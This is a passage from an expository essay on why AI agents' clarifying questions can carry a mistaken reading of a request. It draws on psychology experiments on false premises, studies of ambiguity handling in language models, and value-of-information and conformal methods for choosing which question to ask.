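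For the Moses question, the evidence favours shallow matching. The experiment with Nixon supports it directly, because Nixon is just as wrong as Moses but much less like Noah. Politeness and the effort of correcting are weak explanations, because Speckmann and Unkelbach gave people explicit permission to object and a button for it. Choosing "two" and choosing "can't be answered" each took one click, and people still missed about half of the errors.

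Reder and Kusbit tested politeness another way in 1991. They told some people to answer strictly, by saying "can't say" to any question with an error in it, and told others to overlook small errors. People were faster and more accurate when told to overlook errors. If people normally noticed the error and politely ignored it, strict answering should have been easier, because it leaves out a step. One weakness of this test, as Speckmann and Unkelbach point out, is that it relies on people remembering and following unusual instructions. Their own multiple-choice experiments rely on this less.

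Satisficing has limited support. In two of their experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students up to €12 extra for correct answers and deducted money for wrong ones. Across both, students with the highest pay missed 39% of the errors, compared with 45% for students with no bonus. This small gain came mostly from caution, as the paid students skipped more questions but their number of correct answers didn't clearly rise. Beucler and colleagues found a larger benefit from unlimited time, about 15 percentage points, so thinking longer helps somewhat, but people still missed nearly two thirds of the errors.

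Trust matters more when people can't check the premise themselves. In a variation on Loftus's experiment, Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints*, showed 106 students slides of a car accident and then gave them a questionnaire. For some students, four of the questions presupposed things that weren't in the slides, such as bushes on a street corner. Two days later, these students reported seeing an average of 0.94 of the four missing things, compared with 0.43 for students whose questions had no false presuppositions. A third group answered the same misleading questions but was told that a lawyer for the driver who caused the crash had written them. This group reported an average of 0.54, which was not significantly different from the average for students who hadn't been misled.

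A second experiment, with 111 high-school students, put the false details in a witness statement. Students remembered more of these details when the statement came from a bystander than when it came from the driver at fault. The asker's knowledge seems to matter as well as their motives. Schwarz describes a 1987 study by Smith and Ellsworth in which misleading questions affected people's memories only when they thought the questioner was familiar with the event. The fishbowl experiment fits this, because listeners stopped drawing conclusions from the questions once they knew the interviewer had no basis for asking them.

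Trust mostly explains why people accept a premise when they don't know whether it's true, as with the barn, while shallow matching mostly explains why people who know about Noah miss the wrong name. A user answering an agent could overlook a mistaken premise about what they want or trust one about how the database works.

Politeness and effort may still matter a good deal outside the laboratory. Speckmann and Unkelbach told people to expect unanswerable questions and gave them an easy way to object. A user who notices the word "deleted" often has neither. Typing "thirty days" takes a second, while explaining that they never wanted a deletion takes longer and may feel like starting an argument. These experiments show that removing such obstacles isn't enough to get people to correct the question, but they don't show that the obstacles have no effect.

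### Would users do better?

The best reason to expect more corrections from users is that they know what they wanted. Dodd and Bradshaw remark that nobody is likely to claim that people accept a presupposition they already know to be false. On this view, we can learn little about agents from the witness experiments and the invented issues, because users don't rely on the agent to know what they asked for.

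The Moses experiments are strong evidence against this. Participants knew about Noah too, but they had to think of him at the right moment to notice the error. Agents' misreadings also tend to be close to what the user meant, which makes them harder to spot than wild mistakes would be. In the case from Tang and colleagues, infinite scroll is about as similar to pagination as Moses is to Noah.

People's reports about their own lives can also shift with the wording of a question. Loftus interviewed 40 people about headaches, supposedly for market research. People asked how many other headache products they had tried, with the suggestions "1? 2? 3?", reported an average of 3.3, while those given "1? 5? 10?" reported 5.2. People asked whether they had headaches "frequently" reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked whether they had them "occasionally" reported 0.7. Few people count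 their headaches, so these answers were estimates. A user's wishes are often just as vague. Someone who wants a clean mailing list may never have thought about how far back to go until the agent asks whether to go back two years or five.

The agent may also know more than the user about the database and what the job involves, although the user knows what they want. The backup question involves both kinds of knowledge, so a user could reasonably take "deleted" as a technical detail. Smith and Ellsworth's result suggests that this will happen more often when the agent seems well informed. If the agent begins by saying that it has looked through all the customer records, the user will probably be more inclined to accept what follows, even though reading the records doesn't show what the user meant by "clean up".

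Users may also not know what the agent can do or is about to do. Someone who assumes it can only edit addresses has no reason to think about deletion when the agent asks how many years to go back. They would have to imagine a plan they don't know is possible and then ask whether the agent intends it, which is harder than anything participants in the Moses experiments had to do.

Users have some advantages over people in these experiments. Answering 40 trivia questions is tedious, and nothing bad happens if you get one wrong. A user gets a question or two about a job they care about, and may see signs of trouble later in the conversation. Speckmann and Unkelbach, reviewing earlier work, also note that experts fall for the illusion less often, as do people who have been made suspicious, which one experiment did with a fishy smell. An experienced database administrator would probably stop at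 "deleted records" more often than someone from marketing.

An experiment by Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2025) suggests that people can tell when a question reflects a stereotype about them, and that this can affect how they see the conversation and the other person. Users might similarly sense that an agent has the wrong idea. But in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, answering an assistant's questions made people feel better understood, which gives some reason to doubt this.

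None of these studies measured how often users correct an agent's mistaken question, so any figure is a rough guess. But the Moses experiments at least give us something to work with. Suppose that users who don't want a deletion notice the word "deleted" and object as often as people caught errors in Beucler and colleagues' experiment with unlimited time, which was about 36%. An agent that was 70% sure of its reading before asking should then be about 78% sure after a direct answer:

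0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.64) ≈ 0.78

That is close to the more pessimistic of the two cases above. The true rate may well be higher, because the user cares more about their own project than about Noah's. But it would have to be much higher for an agent to safely delete anything based on "thirty days".

This estimate applies only to the backup question. More time, more suspicion and an easy way to object could all help a user notice the word "deleted", but they would help very little with "Should I go back two years or five?"

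## How a mistaken reading gets into an agent's question

Users often answer a mistaken question without objecting, so it is worth knowing how the mistake gets into the question. By the time an agent asks anything, it has usually picked a reading of the request, looked through some files and drafted a plan. Its question is about something the plan lacks. The customer-records agent might work like this:

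| Stage | What the agent does | What happens to the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Notes that the user wants old customer records deleted | It drops out here, because the notes don't mention correcting anything |
| Explore | Finds the column with each customer's last order date and checks that it has permission to delete | The same table contains duplicates and bad addresses, but the agent has no reason to count them |
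| Plan | Writes a command that deletes old records back to a date it still has to fill in | No step in the plan depends on it |
| Find a gap | Sees that the request gives no date | Correcting records would need a date too, so the gap doesn't hint at a problem |
| Ask | "Should I go back two years or five?" | The user can't see that the agent has ruled it out |

After the first stage, the agent works competently on the wrong task. It has already written "delete" in its notes, so it doesn't ask what "clean up" means and instead asks about the date, which its plan needs to run.

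The evidence for this account comes from separate studies of its stages. The full sequence is an inference from them, and some steps have much better support than others.

### Settling on one reading

Models can often identify a question as ambiguous when asked, but still answer it without mentioning the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the version of the film. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models flagged well over half of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When the researchers simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most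 often, did so in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, by Saparina and Lapata, suggests that a model may not consider alternative readings before it answers. The researchers used database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers. If a model considered both readings, it should sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. But when the researchers sampled ten responses to each request from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the ten never covered all the valid readings of any request. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, ten responses covered all the valid answers 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a single response. Running an agent several times is therefore a poor way to find a second reading.

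Telling a model to look for other readings of a request doesn't reliably make it find them. Saparina and Lapata asked models to list up to five interpretations of each request, with an answer for each. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, found all the valid answers for 8.4% of the ambiguous database requests at its lowest reasoning setting and 16.0% at its highest.

They then trained Qwen3 4B to produce these lists by rewarding it for good ones. For an ambiguous database request, the reward was:

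reward = valid answers found / all valid answers

For a clear request, it was:

reward = correct answers given / all answers given

The first formula rewards the model for covering every reading, and the second penalises it for inventing extra ones. The training data needed only the valid answers, not written interpretations. After training, the model found every valid answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, up from 3.8%. Human judges found that about nine in ten of its interpretations fitted the answers it paired with them.

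The trained model still treated clear questions about a passage as ambiguous and kept adding alternative answers, so only 40.7% of the answers it gave to them were correct. But this small model's large lead over GPT-5.4 shows that a model can learn to consider several readings, and that size and longer reasoning don't automatically provide this skill.

### Exploring and planning

Looking around before asking saves the user from needless questions, but it may also make the agent less likely to ask a necessary one. When Su and Cardie gave models relevant Wikipedia passages with the questions, the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages didn't help them recognise ambiguous questions, and mostly made them more likely to call a question clear. Su and Cardie think that models take supporting text as a sign that they can answer. An agent that has found a date column and permission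 to delete might likewise take them as signs that it understands the job, though this experiment didn't involve agents.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use "premature commitment" for cases where an agent settles on an interpretation early and so misses the chance to revise it. They ran Llama-3.1-70B with search tools ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal activations across the runs. Runs with similar activations at the fourth step also tended to be similar in length, with a modest correlation of 0.35. This suggests that the agent's behaviour had begun to settle by then.

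However, the overlap in what the runs had read predicted their similarity better, with a correlation of 0.63, and could account for most of the link with activations. The measure also didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the study shows that agents settle, but not that they settle too soon. The finding about what the runs had read is still relevant, because the customer-records agent chose what to look at with deletion in mind. It would find plenty about dates and permissions and little about duplicates. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't give agents a mistaken reading of a request and track what they searched for.

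*Ambig-DS* (2026) describes an agent that built its plan on a wrong reading. The original task was to forecast bike rentals. In the ambiguous version, the agent had to work out what to predict from a table with columns called "val_1" and "val_2". It constructed a plausible target from the data, trained a model to predict it and handed in a valid submission. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692, but there was no crash or error that might have made it reconsider. When the agent could ask and learned the intended target, its score returned to 0.937.

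Once the agent has written a plan, its own words can also affect how it reads the request. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues, compared giving a model all its instructions at once with revealing them over several turns. Spreading them out reduced performance by roughly 30%, which the researchers attributed to models making assumptions early and sticking to them. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews this and similar work, and suggests that models may rely too heavily on their own earlier turns. It cites a study in which removing all of a model's previous replies sometimes did no harm to the conversation. In the customer-records case, "clean up" appears once in the user's message, while "delete" could appear a dozen times in the agent's notes and commands. The agent could plausibly drift further from the user's wording as it works, but this is an extrapolation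 from chat to agents.

### Asking about the gap

Gaps in an agent's plan are more likely to concern details than the overall goal. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared the work of three coding agents with lists of what they should have established before writing code. All three did best on the intent and scope of the task, and worse on matters such as code structure. Claude Code's plans covered 79.7% of the expected information about where to make changes, 64.5% of the information about how to make them, and 41.6% of the information about constraints and testing. An agent that asks about whatever it lacks will therefore mostly ask about details.

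These results also suggest that agents usually get the main goal right, at least on software issues. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) found something similar in *ClarEval* when they made programming tasks ambiguous. In its first reply, the best agent asked about 86.7% of the key points of intent but only 66.1% of the missing technical requirements. Agents had particular trouble when a vague term replaced a precise one. A vague term like "clean up" is harder to notice than a missing goal because it looks like an instruction the agent can already follow.

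The best evidence that a question inherits the agent's reading comes from another experiment by Saparina and Lapata. They built a system that asks before it answers:

1. A model lists possible interpretations of an ambiguous request.
2. A model writes an open-ended question to find out which one is right.
3. A larger model plays the user and gives every reply it thinks a user might give.
4. The model that wrote the question produces an answer for each reply.

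The table shows how often the system found all the valid answers. In the first three rows, the untrained Qwen3 4B wrote the questions and answers, and only the list of interpretations changed.

| Setup | Database requests | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| No list of interpretations | 8.4% | 36.6% |
| List from the untrained model | 6.1% | 41.5% |
| List from the trained model | 59.5% | 52.9% |
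| Trained model writes the list, questions and answers | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| Trained model lists interpretations with answers and asks nothing | 74.1% | 61.0% |

A better list of possible readings improved results greatly on the database requests, while a poor list was slightly worse than none. A model apparently can't write a good question if it starts from the wrong readings. However, the simulated user and the answering model also saw the list, so these results don't isolate the effect of the question.

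Saparina and Lapata examined typical failures by hand and found three main causes. Some questions addressed the wrong ambiguity or failed to separate the readings. Sometimes the simulated user left out plausible replies. The simulated user and the answering model could also converge on the same reading, so that other valid answers were lost even though the system had asked a clarifying question. They don't report how common each cause was.

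The trained model's lists also beat ACT, an earlier method that teaches a model to ask clarifying questions, scoring 83.0 to ACT's 75.1 for similarity to the correct answers on questions about a passage. However, the two methods used different underlying models. These results don't prove that listing interpretations is better than asking. The comparison with the four-step system rewarded finding every valid answer, but a real user wants only one. Also, nobody had trained the models in that system to write good questions.

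*CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask better questions, gives an example in which agents asked for clarification but still missed the mistake. The task was to choose between "awful huge iron walking sock" and "huge awful iron walking sock", and the request wrongly said that adjective order depends on word length. Agents trained with two other methods asked questions that didn't challenge this rule, then followed it and chose the wrong phrase. The CLEAT agent questioned the rule, and the simulated user accepted the correction. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, and the mistake was in the request, not in the agents' reading of it.

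Someone answering an agent's questions may have little chance to correct a reading the agent never mentions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests coding agents by having them inspect a client's materials and then question a simulated client. The client corrects any interpretation the agent proposes, but otherwise answers only what was asked. If an agent asked "two years or five?", the client would probably pick a number without correcting a mistaken reading behind the question.

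These studies make it plausible that an agent's question comes from its plan, but none traced a question to the line of the plan that prompted it.

### Why the agent doesn't catch the mistake

The agent could still notice the assumption while writing its question, but models don't often check understanding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that in logs of real conversations, people were three times as likely as models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make follow-up requests.

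Models also let false premises pass when they know better. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models from 2024 about German parties' positions. Some questions were direct, such as whether a party supported permanent border controls. Others presupposed the opposite of the party's real position, such as "Did voters resent the fact that…". The researchers collected 2,646 replies to these loaded questions from each model:

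| Model | Accepted the false premise | Rejected it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 38.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 20.7% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 10.4% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o did much better in the same group's other study, but that study used blatant falsehoods. The premises here were wrong but believable, so they are more like an agent's misreadings.

Ignorance explains only part of this. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six related direct questions correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three of its replies for only 52.69% of the loaded questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o also answered direct questions correctly more often when the right answer was "yes" (89.5%) than when it was "no" (63.6%).

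An agent checking its own question has nobody to offend, so politeness shouldn't be a problem. But it has to contradict its own notes, and none of these loaded questions tested that. Newer models may also do better than those from 2024.

The agent can't rely on low confidence as a warning either. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 of Yu and colleagues' Reddit questions, half of which had false presuppositions. Measures of the models' confidence in their answers did little or no better than chance at telling the two halves apart. If the same is true of an agent's own questions, "Should I go back two years or five?" will seem as sound to the agent as any other question.

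### Is the user's vagueness to blame?

One could object that the fault lies with whoever wrote "clean up", since users tend to be vague. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. The most common score for how specific users' wording was, on a six-point scale, was 2.

They also looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, from an unclear request to a wrong answer. It appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The user caused it in 19.4% of these and the model in 38.6%. In the remaining 42.0%, or about 21% of all conversations, the model misread the request because it was vague, and the two problems compounded each other.

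These figures are rough. A model labelled the conversations, and the researchers couldn't check its labels because privacy rules limited them to aggregated data. They had tuned each labelling prompt on ten conversations from a public dataset until the model matched their own labels, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy on new conversations. The data also excluded agent products such as Claude Code. A mistake that the user's answer seemed to confirm might not look like friction, because the conversation would appear to go smoothly.

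Tang and colleagues studied coding agents and found that 44.10% of the episodes in which an agent misread what the developer wanted involved a request with an important gap. The agent wasn't necessarily responsible for all the others, since the cause was often unclear from the logs, and the model's cause labels matched experts' labels only 72% of the time.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, make a more careful case that the problem starts with how users express themselves. They separate working out what a user wants from doing it:

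chance of a given response = sum over possible readings of (chance of choosing the reading × chance of giving that response on the reading)

Liu and colleagues think models are good at carrying out a reading of a request but struggle to choose the right one, because the user has left out information that would settle it. The model then assumes the user means what an average user would mean, and making the model larger only improves its guess about the average user. If most people who ask for old records to be "cleaned up" want them deleted, the agent's guess is reasonable, even though it is wrong for this user. Liu and colleagues would add a second model that uses what it has learned from past conversations to rewrite vague requests in full.

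This explains why an agent has to guess, but not why it treats the guess as settled. Saparina and Lapata's trained model also couldn't know which reading a user had in mind, but it usually found all the possible readings. An agent only has to notice that a request has two readings to know that it should ask.

Liu and colleagues also point out that models often take a fragmentary follow-up as confirmation of what they had assumed. A one-word reply like "five" is such a follow-up, and in this case the agent invited it by asking for a number.

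## Deciding which question to ask first

An agent often has several questions it could ask, but users will only put up with a few. For the customer records, it could ask a *reading question* to find out which reading of the request is right, such as "What would you like done with the old records?" Or it could ask a *detail question* to settle a detail within one reading, such as how long to keep a backup. The agent needs the detail to carry out its plan, but it should usually ask the reading question first.

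Decision theorists compare questions by their *value of information*, an idea from the 1960s. A question is worth the loss we expect it to prevent, less the cost of asking:

value of a question = expected loss if the agent acts now − expected loss if it acts on the answer − cost of asking

An answer can prevent a loss only if it changes what the agent does. If every possible reply leads to the same action, the question wastes the user's time.

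### How the sum goes wrong

Suppose the agent is certain that the user wants a deletion but doesn't know whether to keep a backup for thirty days or a year. In this invented example, interrupting the user with one question counts as a loss of 1, and a wrong guess counts as a loss of 4. The two periods are equally likely, so guessing has an expected loss of 2. Asking avoids that loss but adds a loss of 1 for the interruption, so the backup question has a net benefit of 1.

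The same agent would value the reading question at −1. The agent is certain the user would answer "delete them", so the answer couldn't change its plan, and asking would still subtract 1. It therefore asks about the backup. Its arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it won't help.

Now suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.70 to deletion, 0.25 to merging and correcting, and 0.05 to something else, and that a wrong action results in a loss of 10. Deleting the records then has an expected loss of 3 from the possible misreading alone. A reading question that removes this loss is worth 3 − 1 = 2, twice what the backup question seemed to be worth.

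### Comparing the questions

The backup question could also reveal the misreading, if the user objects to the word "deleted". Let c be the chance that a user corrects a wrong premise. An agent that asks only the backup question pays 1 for asking. In 30% of cases the user doesn't want a deletion, and a share 1 − c of those users won't object, so the expected cost is:

1 + 0.30 × (1 − c) × 10 = 1 + 3(1 − c)

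If the agent starts with an open reading question, it needs the backup question only when the user wants a deletion:

1 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.7

The two are equal when c is about 0.77, so the backup question is better only if more than about three quarters of the users who don't want a deletion would object.

| What the agent asks | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Backup question only, and nobody objects | 4.0 |
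| Backup question only, and 36% object (the rate at which people with unlimited time caught errors in the Moses experiment) | 2.9 |
| Backup question only, and 77% object | 1.7 |
| "Should I delete them, or merge and correct them?", then the backup question if needed | 2.2 |
| "What would you like done with them?", then the backup question if needed | 1.7 |

The two-option reading question has a higher expected loss than the open one because it leaves out the 5% of users who want something else. If those users pick one of the options anyway, the expected loss rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The two-option question is still better than the backup question unless more than 60% of users would object to a wrong premise.

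For "Should I go back two years or five?", c is 0 because the wording gives the user nothing to object to. Asking only that question has a loss of 4. An agent correcting addresses would also need the date, so asking the reading question first and then the date has a loss of up to 2, still half as much.

This gives a rule for premises behind the question. Asking the extra question about what the request means is a loss of 1 and prevents an expected loss of 10 times the chance that the agent has misread the request, so it is worth asking if that chance is above 10%. If a wrong deletion is a loss of 100, the threshold falls to 1%. An agent probably can't be 99% sure what "clean up" means from the request alone.

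The calculation favors the open question because it assumes the user always answers it clearly. Someone could reply "just tidy them up", which leaves the request unclear. But at the 36% objection rate, the backup question would be the better one to ask first only if the open question failed for more than a third of the people who don't want a deletion.

### How often users object

Some real data on c come from older telephone systems. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, analysed 449 sessions with RoomLine, a system that booked conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University and often misheard its callers. How often callers corrected it depended on how it presented the mistake:

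| How the system presented a wrong value | Example | Callers who corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked outright whether it was right | "Did you say 10 a.m.?" | 250 of 279 (90%) |
| Repeated it deliberately before the next question | "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" | 111 of 229 (48%) |
| Happened to mention it | "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.", followed by a question about room size | 138 of 457 (30%) |

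The backup question is most like the last of these, because it mentions the deletion only in passing. Its expected loss would be 3.1 at a correction rate of 30% and about 2.5 at 48%, both well above the 1.7 for an open question about how to read the request.

These rates may understate how often people correct errors they care about. Bohus found that callers mostly ignored mistakes that didn't affect their booking. When the system repeated a wrong value by design, callers let 118 errors pass at first. They later corrected 47 of the 61 that mattered for the booking, but only 2 of the 57 that didn't.

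So callers missed at least 61 errors that mattered the first time. Even if all 111 immediate corrections concerned errors that mattered, callers caught at most 111 of 172 straight away, or 65%, which is below the break-even of 77%. Callers could also object late because the system hadn't booked the room yet, but a user who objects two turns after the agent deletes the records may be too late.

People may object to a question more often in text than on a call, because they can reread it.

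### Choosing the question that splits the options

Rather than asking a model to think of a good question, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have it compare possible solutions:

1. The model samples several solutions that fit the request.
2. It drafts several questions.
3. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each solution were the one the user wanted.
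4. It asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

For example, a user who asks for a function that searches a list might want it to return an item's position, or to return true or false. If half the sampled programs do one and half do the other, asking which the user wants will rule out half of them.

The score for a question is its *expected information gain*, meaning how much its answer should reduce uncertainty. If pₖ is the share of sampled solutions that give answer k, the score is:

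− sum over all answers of pₖ × log₂ pₖ

A question scores 1 bit if it splits the solutions in half and 0 if all the solutions give the same answer. Choosing questions by this score worked better than having the model reason directly about which question to ask, both in a game of twenty questions and in programming tasks.

But it can't detect a reading that is missing from the sample. Suppose the customer-records agent samples ten solutions that all delete records, half going back two years and half going back five. "Two years or five?" gets the top score for a question with two answers, and "Delete or correct?" gets 0 because no solution corrects records. This could easily happen. In Saparina and Lapata's tests, ten responses from a small model never covered all the valid readings of an ambiguous database request.

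Kobalczyk and colleagues try to get more varied solutions by making the model's sampling more random or by asking it for a diverse list. They also treat every compatible solution as equally likely, so that the model's estimate of what most people want doesn't outweigh a less common reading. Both should help, but only if the model can produce a solution based on that reading.

Even when the sample includes both readings, the agent could still choose the wrong question. If seven solutions delete records and three correct them, "Delete or correct?" scores 0.88 bits, while a question about the date that splits the solutions evenly scores 1 bit. The agent would ask about the date, although a wrong deletion would do far more harm than a wrong date. The method can subtract a penalty for asking, but its score doesn't include the harm of acting on a wrong reading.

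It also assumes that users answer truthfully, and the researchers acknowledge that people sometimes give wrong answers or don't know. But a truthful answer isn't enough here, because the agent still deletes the records after the user truthfully says "five."

### Estimating what the answer is worth

A method that estimates losses should do better, provided it considers the right readings. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one called REVOIR. In its basic form, a model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then scales the scores to add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.

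For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates a reply from a user with each of the five intentions and estimates how good its work would be after that reply. It asks the best question only if the expected result, after subtracting for the burden on the user, is better than the result it expects from acting now.

The researchers tested it with simulated users, including on household tasks such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, like non-dairy milk. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with REVOIR given examples of users' preferences in its prompt:

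| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Always asking | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| Model trained to ask useful questions | 44.1% | 9.8 |

On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR had a smaller advantage over choosing questions by information gain. With a small Llama model, its best score was 0.553 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions. A version that used information gain scored at most 0.540 and asked up to 9 questions. Answering without asking anything scored 0.495.

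Raising a model's reasoning setting is a poor substitute. When GPT-5.4-mini could choose whether to ask, it asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

REVOIR has no direct way to represent a reading the agent hasn't listed, because the probabilities of the five listed readings always add up to 1. REVOIR does draw up a new list after each reply, so a reply like "I never wanted anything deleted" could lead it to add the right reading, though a reply of "five" probably wouldn't.

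The simulated replies are another weak point. In the tests on factual questions, the prompt in REVOIR instructs the imagined user to say "That is irrelevant" if a question doesn't apply to what they meant. An agent using this prompt would probably expect anyone who didn't want a deletion to object to the backup question. That assumes c is close to 1, which cuts the expected cost of the backup question to about 1 and makes it look better than the reading question. Anyone adapting the method could fix this by making the imagined users object only as often as real people do.

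REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can underestimate the value of a reading question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes the general point that a question with little immediate value may lead to a useful follow-up.

In the customer-records example, suppose an agent wrongly assumes that it would have to guess the backup period after asking the reading question. It would calculate that question's expected loss as 1 + 0.70 × 2 = 2.4 instead of 1.7. It would then prefer the backup question whenever it expected more than about 53% of users to object, although the true break-even is 77%. Other researchers train models to make these choices, as in *CLEAT* and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026).

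Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove a version of a well-known result, that free information can't make the expected outcome worse if the agent then picks the best action, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. But the proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that users give each reply as often as those beliefs predict. An agent that takes "five" as evidence for deletion breaks the first assumption, so the result doesn't apply to it.

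### Leaving room for an unlisted reading

Chatbots that handle a fixed set of requests can offer a stronger guarantee. den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, start with a classifier that scores every intent on a list, such as the things a bank's customers ask for. They run it on examples whose intent they know and find a cut-off that keeps the right intent in, say, 99% of them. For a new request, the system keeps every intent that passes the cut-off:

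- If one intent remains, it goes ahead.
- If between two and seven remain, it asks the user to choose.
- If more than seven remain, it asks the user to rephrase or passes them to a person.

This technique is called *conformal prediction*. If α is the error rate the designer will accept, it guarantees that:

chance that the right intent is among those kept ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds on average, not for each request, and only if new requests resemble the examples used to set the cut-off. On data from a Dutch bank, with a target of 90%, the system rejected 11% of requests as too ambiguous. Among the requests it accepted, it kept the right intent 91% of the time and went ahead without a question on 25%. Its questions on this data offered 3.46 options on average, the most in any test.

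However, the guarantee covers only intents on the list. The system can sometimes detect unlisted requests because too many intents pass the cut-off, but this is unreliable. On a scale where 1 means no misses or false alarms, the standard version scored 0.76 on one dataset and 0.07 on another. Tuning it on examples of unlisted requests raised the scores to 0.90 and 0.91, but den Hengst and colleagues note that those settings would produce more and longer questions in ordinary use. The guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that makes up a new list of readings for each request.

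Bohus built a model that tracks the few most likely values for each piece of information and assigns the remaining probability to "other", which covers any unlisted answer. In one of his illustrations, a flight-booking system recognizes a city name as "Boston" but gives it a probability of only 0.23, leaving 0.77 for "other". It asks, "Did you say Boston?" The system recognizes the reply as "no" followed by "Austin" or "Aspen", so it updates the probabilities to 0.42 for Aspen, 0.23 for Austin, 0.10 for Boston and 0.25 for "other".

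This model improved on RoomLine's original rules. Under those rules, if the system repeated a value before its next question and the caller neither said "no" nor gave a different value, the system raised its confidence in the value to 0.95. An agent makes the same mistake of treating a lack of objection as confirmation when it takes the answer "five" to mean that the user wants a deletion.

Bohus compared these rules with models that learned from past calls how to interpret a reply. The table shows how often the system's belief about a value was wrong:

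| What the system did | Before the reply | After the reply, original rules | After the reply, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked outright whether the value was right | 30.8% | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| Repeated the value before its next question | 30.3% | 26.1% | 14.0% |

The learned models used clues such as whether the reply contained a new value and how often the system misheard that value. Bohus and Rudnicky (2006), in *A K Hypotheses + Other Belief Updating Model*, report that the approach also significantly improved task success and efficiency in a user study. They later found a small defect in how they had chosen the clues, but further experiments suggested it made little difference.

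The "other" category covers only an unlisted value for something the system already knows it needs, such as a different departure city, so it doesn't cover a caller who wants a train. In the customer records example, "some other number of years" wouldn't help a user who wants addresses corrected. The agent has to reserve some probability for another reading of the request, as the worked example does with its 0.05.

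None of these methods shows how large that share should be for an agent's requests. A developer could estimate it from past jobs by counting how often the user wanted something that wasn't on the agent's list. A rough estimate is better than zero, because an agent that gives unlisted readings no probability has no reason to ask an open question.

### When it is better not to ask

Every question interrupts someone, and users who are asked too many will start answering without thinking or stop using the agent. If a mistake is easy to undo, acting can be the better choice. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of misreading the request. If a mistake would be twice as bad as the interruption, acting does only 0.6 times as much harm on average as asking. A question about the reading is worth asking only if a wrong action would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as the interruption.

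For quick, reversible work, the agent can state its assumption and proceed: "I'm taking 'clean up' to mean merging duplicates and fixing addresses. I'll work on a copy and won't delete anything." The user can read this in a few seconds and only needs to reply if the assumption is wrong. The agent can sometimes cover every reading in its answer, but not when the readings conflict, such as when one means deleting a record and another means correcting it.

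Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that acting first can save effort when users can correct the result. With the small Llama model and the highest message-length limit, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. By contrast, a method that asked until it was confident enough went from 3.9 questions to a combined 11.9 questions and corrections when users could correct it.

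Those were simulated users, who may be more demanding than real ones. When the researchers asked people to judge 18 conversations in which the simulated user had rejected the final answer, people found the answer satisfactory in 10. Some of those answers conflicted with what the simulated user was supposed to have meant. Acting first is therefore safest when a mistake would be both obvious and reversible. A badly formatted report meets both conditions, but a few hundred missing customers might go unnoticed until after Friday's mailing.

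The loss from asking a question also depends on when the agent asks it. If the user has gone home, waiting for a reply could hold up the job overnight. Suppose that raises the loss from 1 to 5, while the expected loss from a misreading is still 3. If the agent had to choose between deleting the records without asking and waiting, deleting them would have the lower expected loss. But it can also find the duplicates, list the old records and prepare the corrections on a copy, then leave the question of which reading the user meant for the morning.

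## Wording the question so that the user can reject its premise

An agent that has worked out what to ask can still word it badly. The wording affects whether a user who wants something else will notice the mistake, and how much work it takes to say so. Here are both customer-records questions in five other forms:

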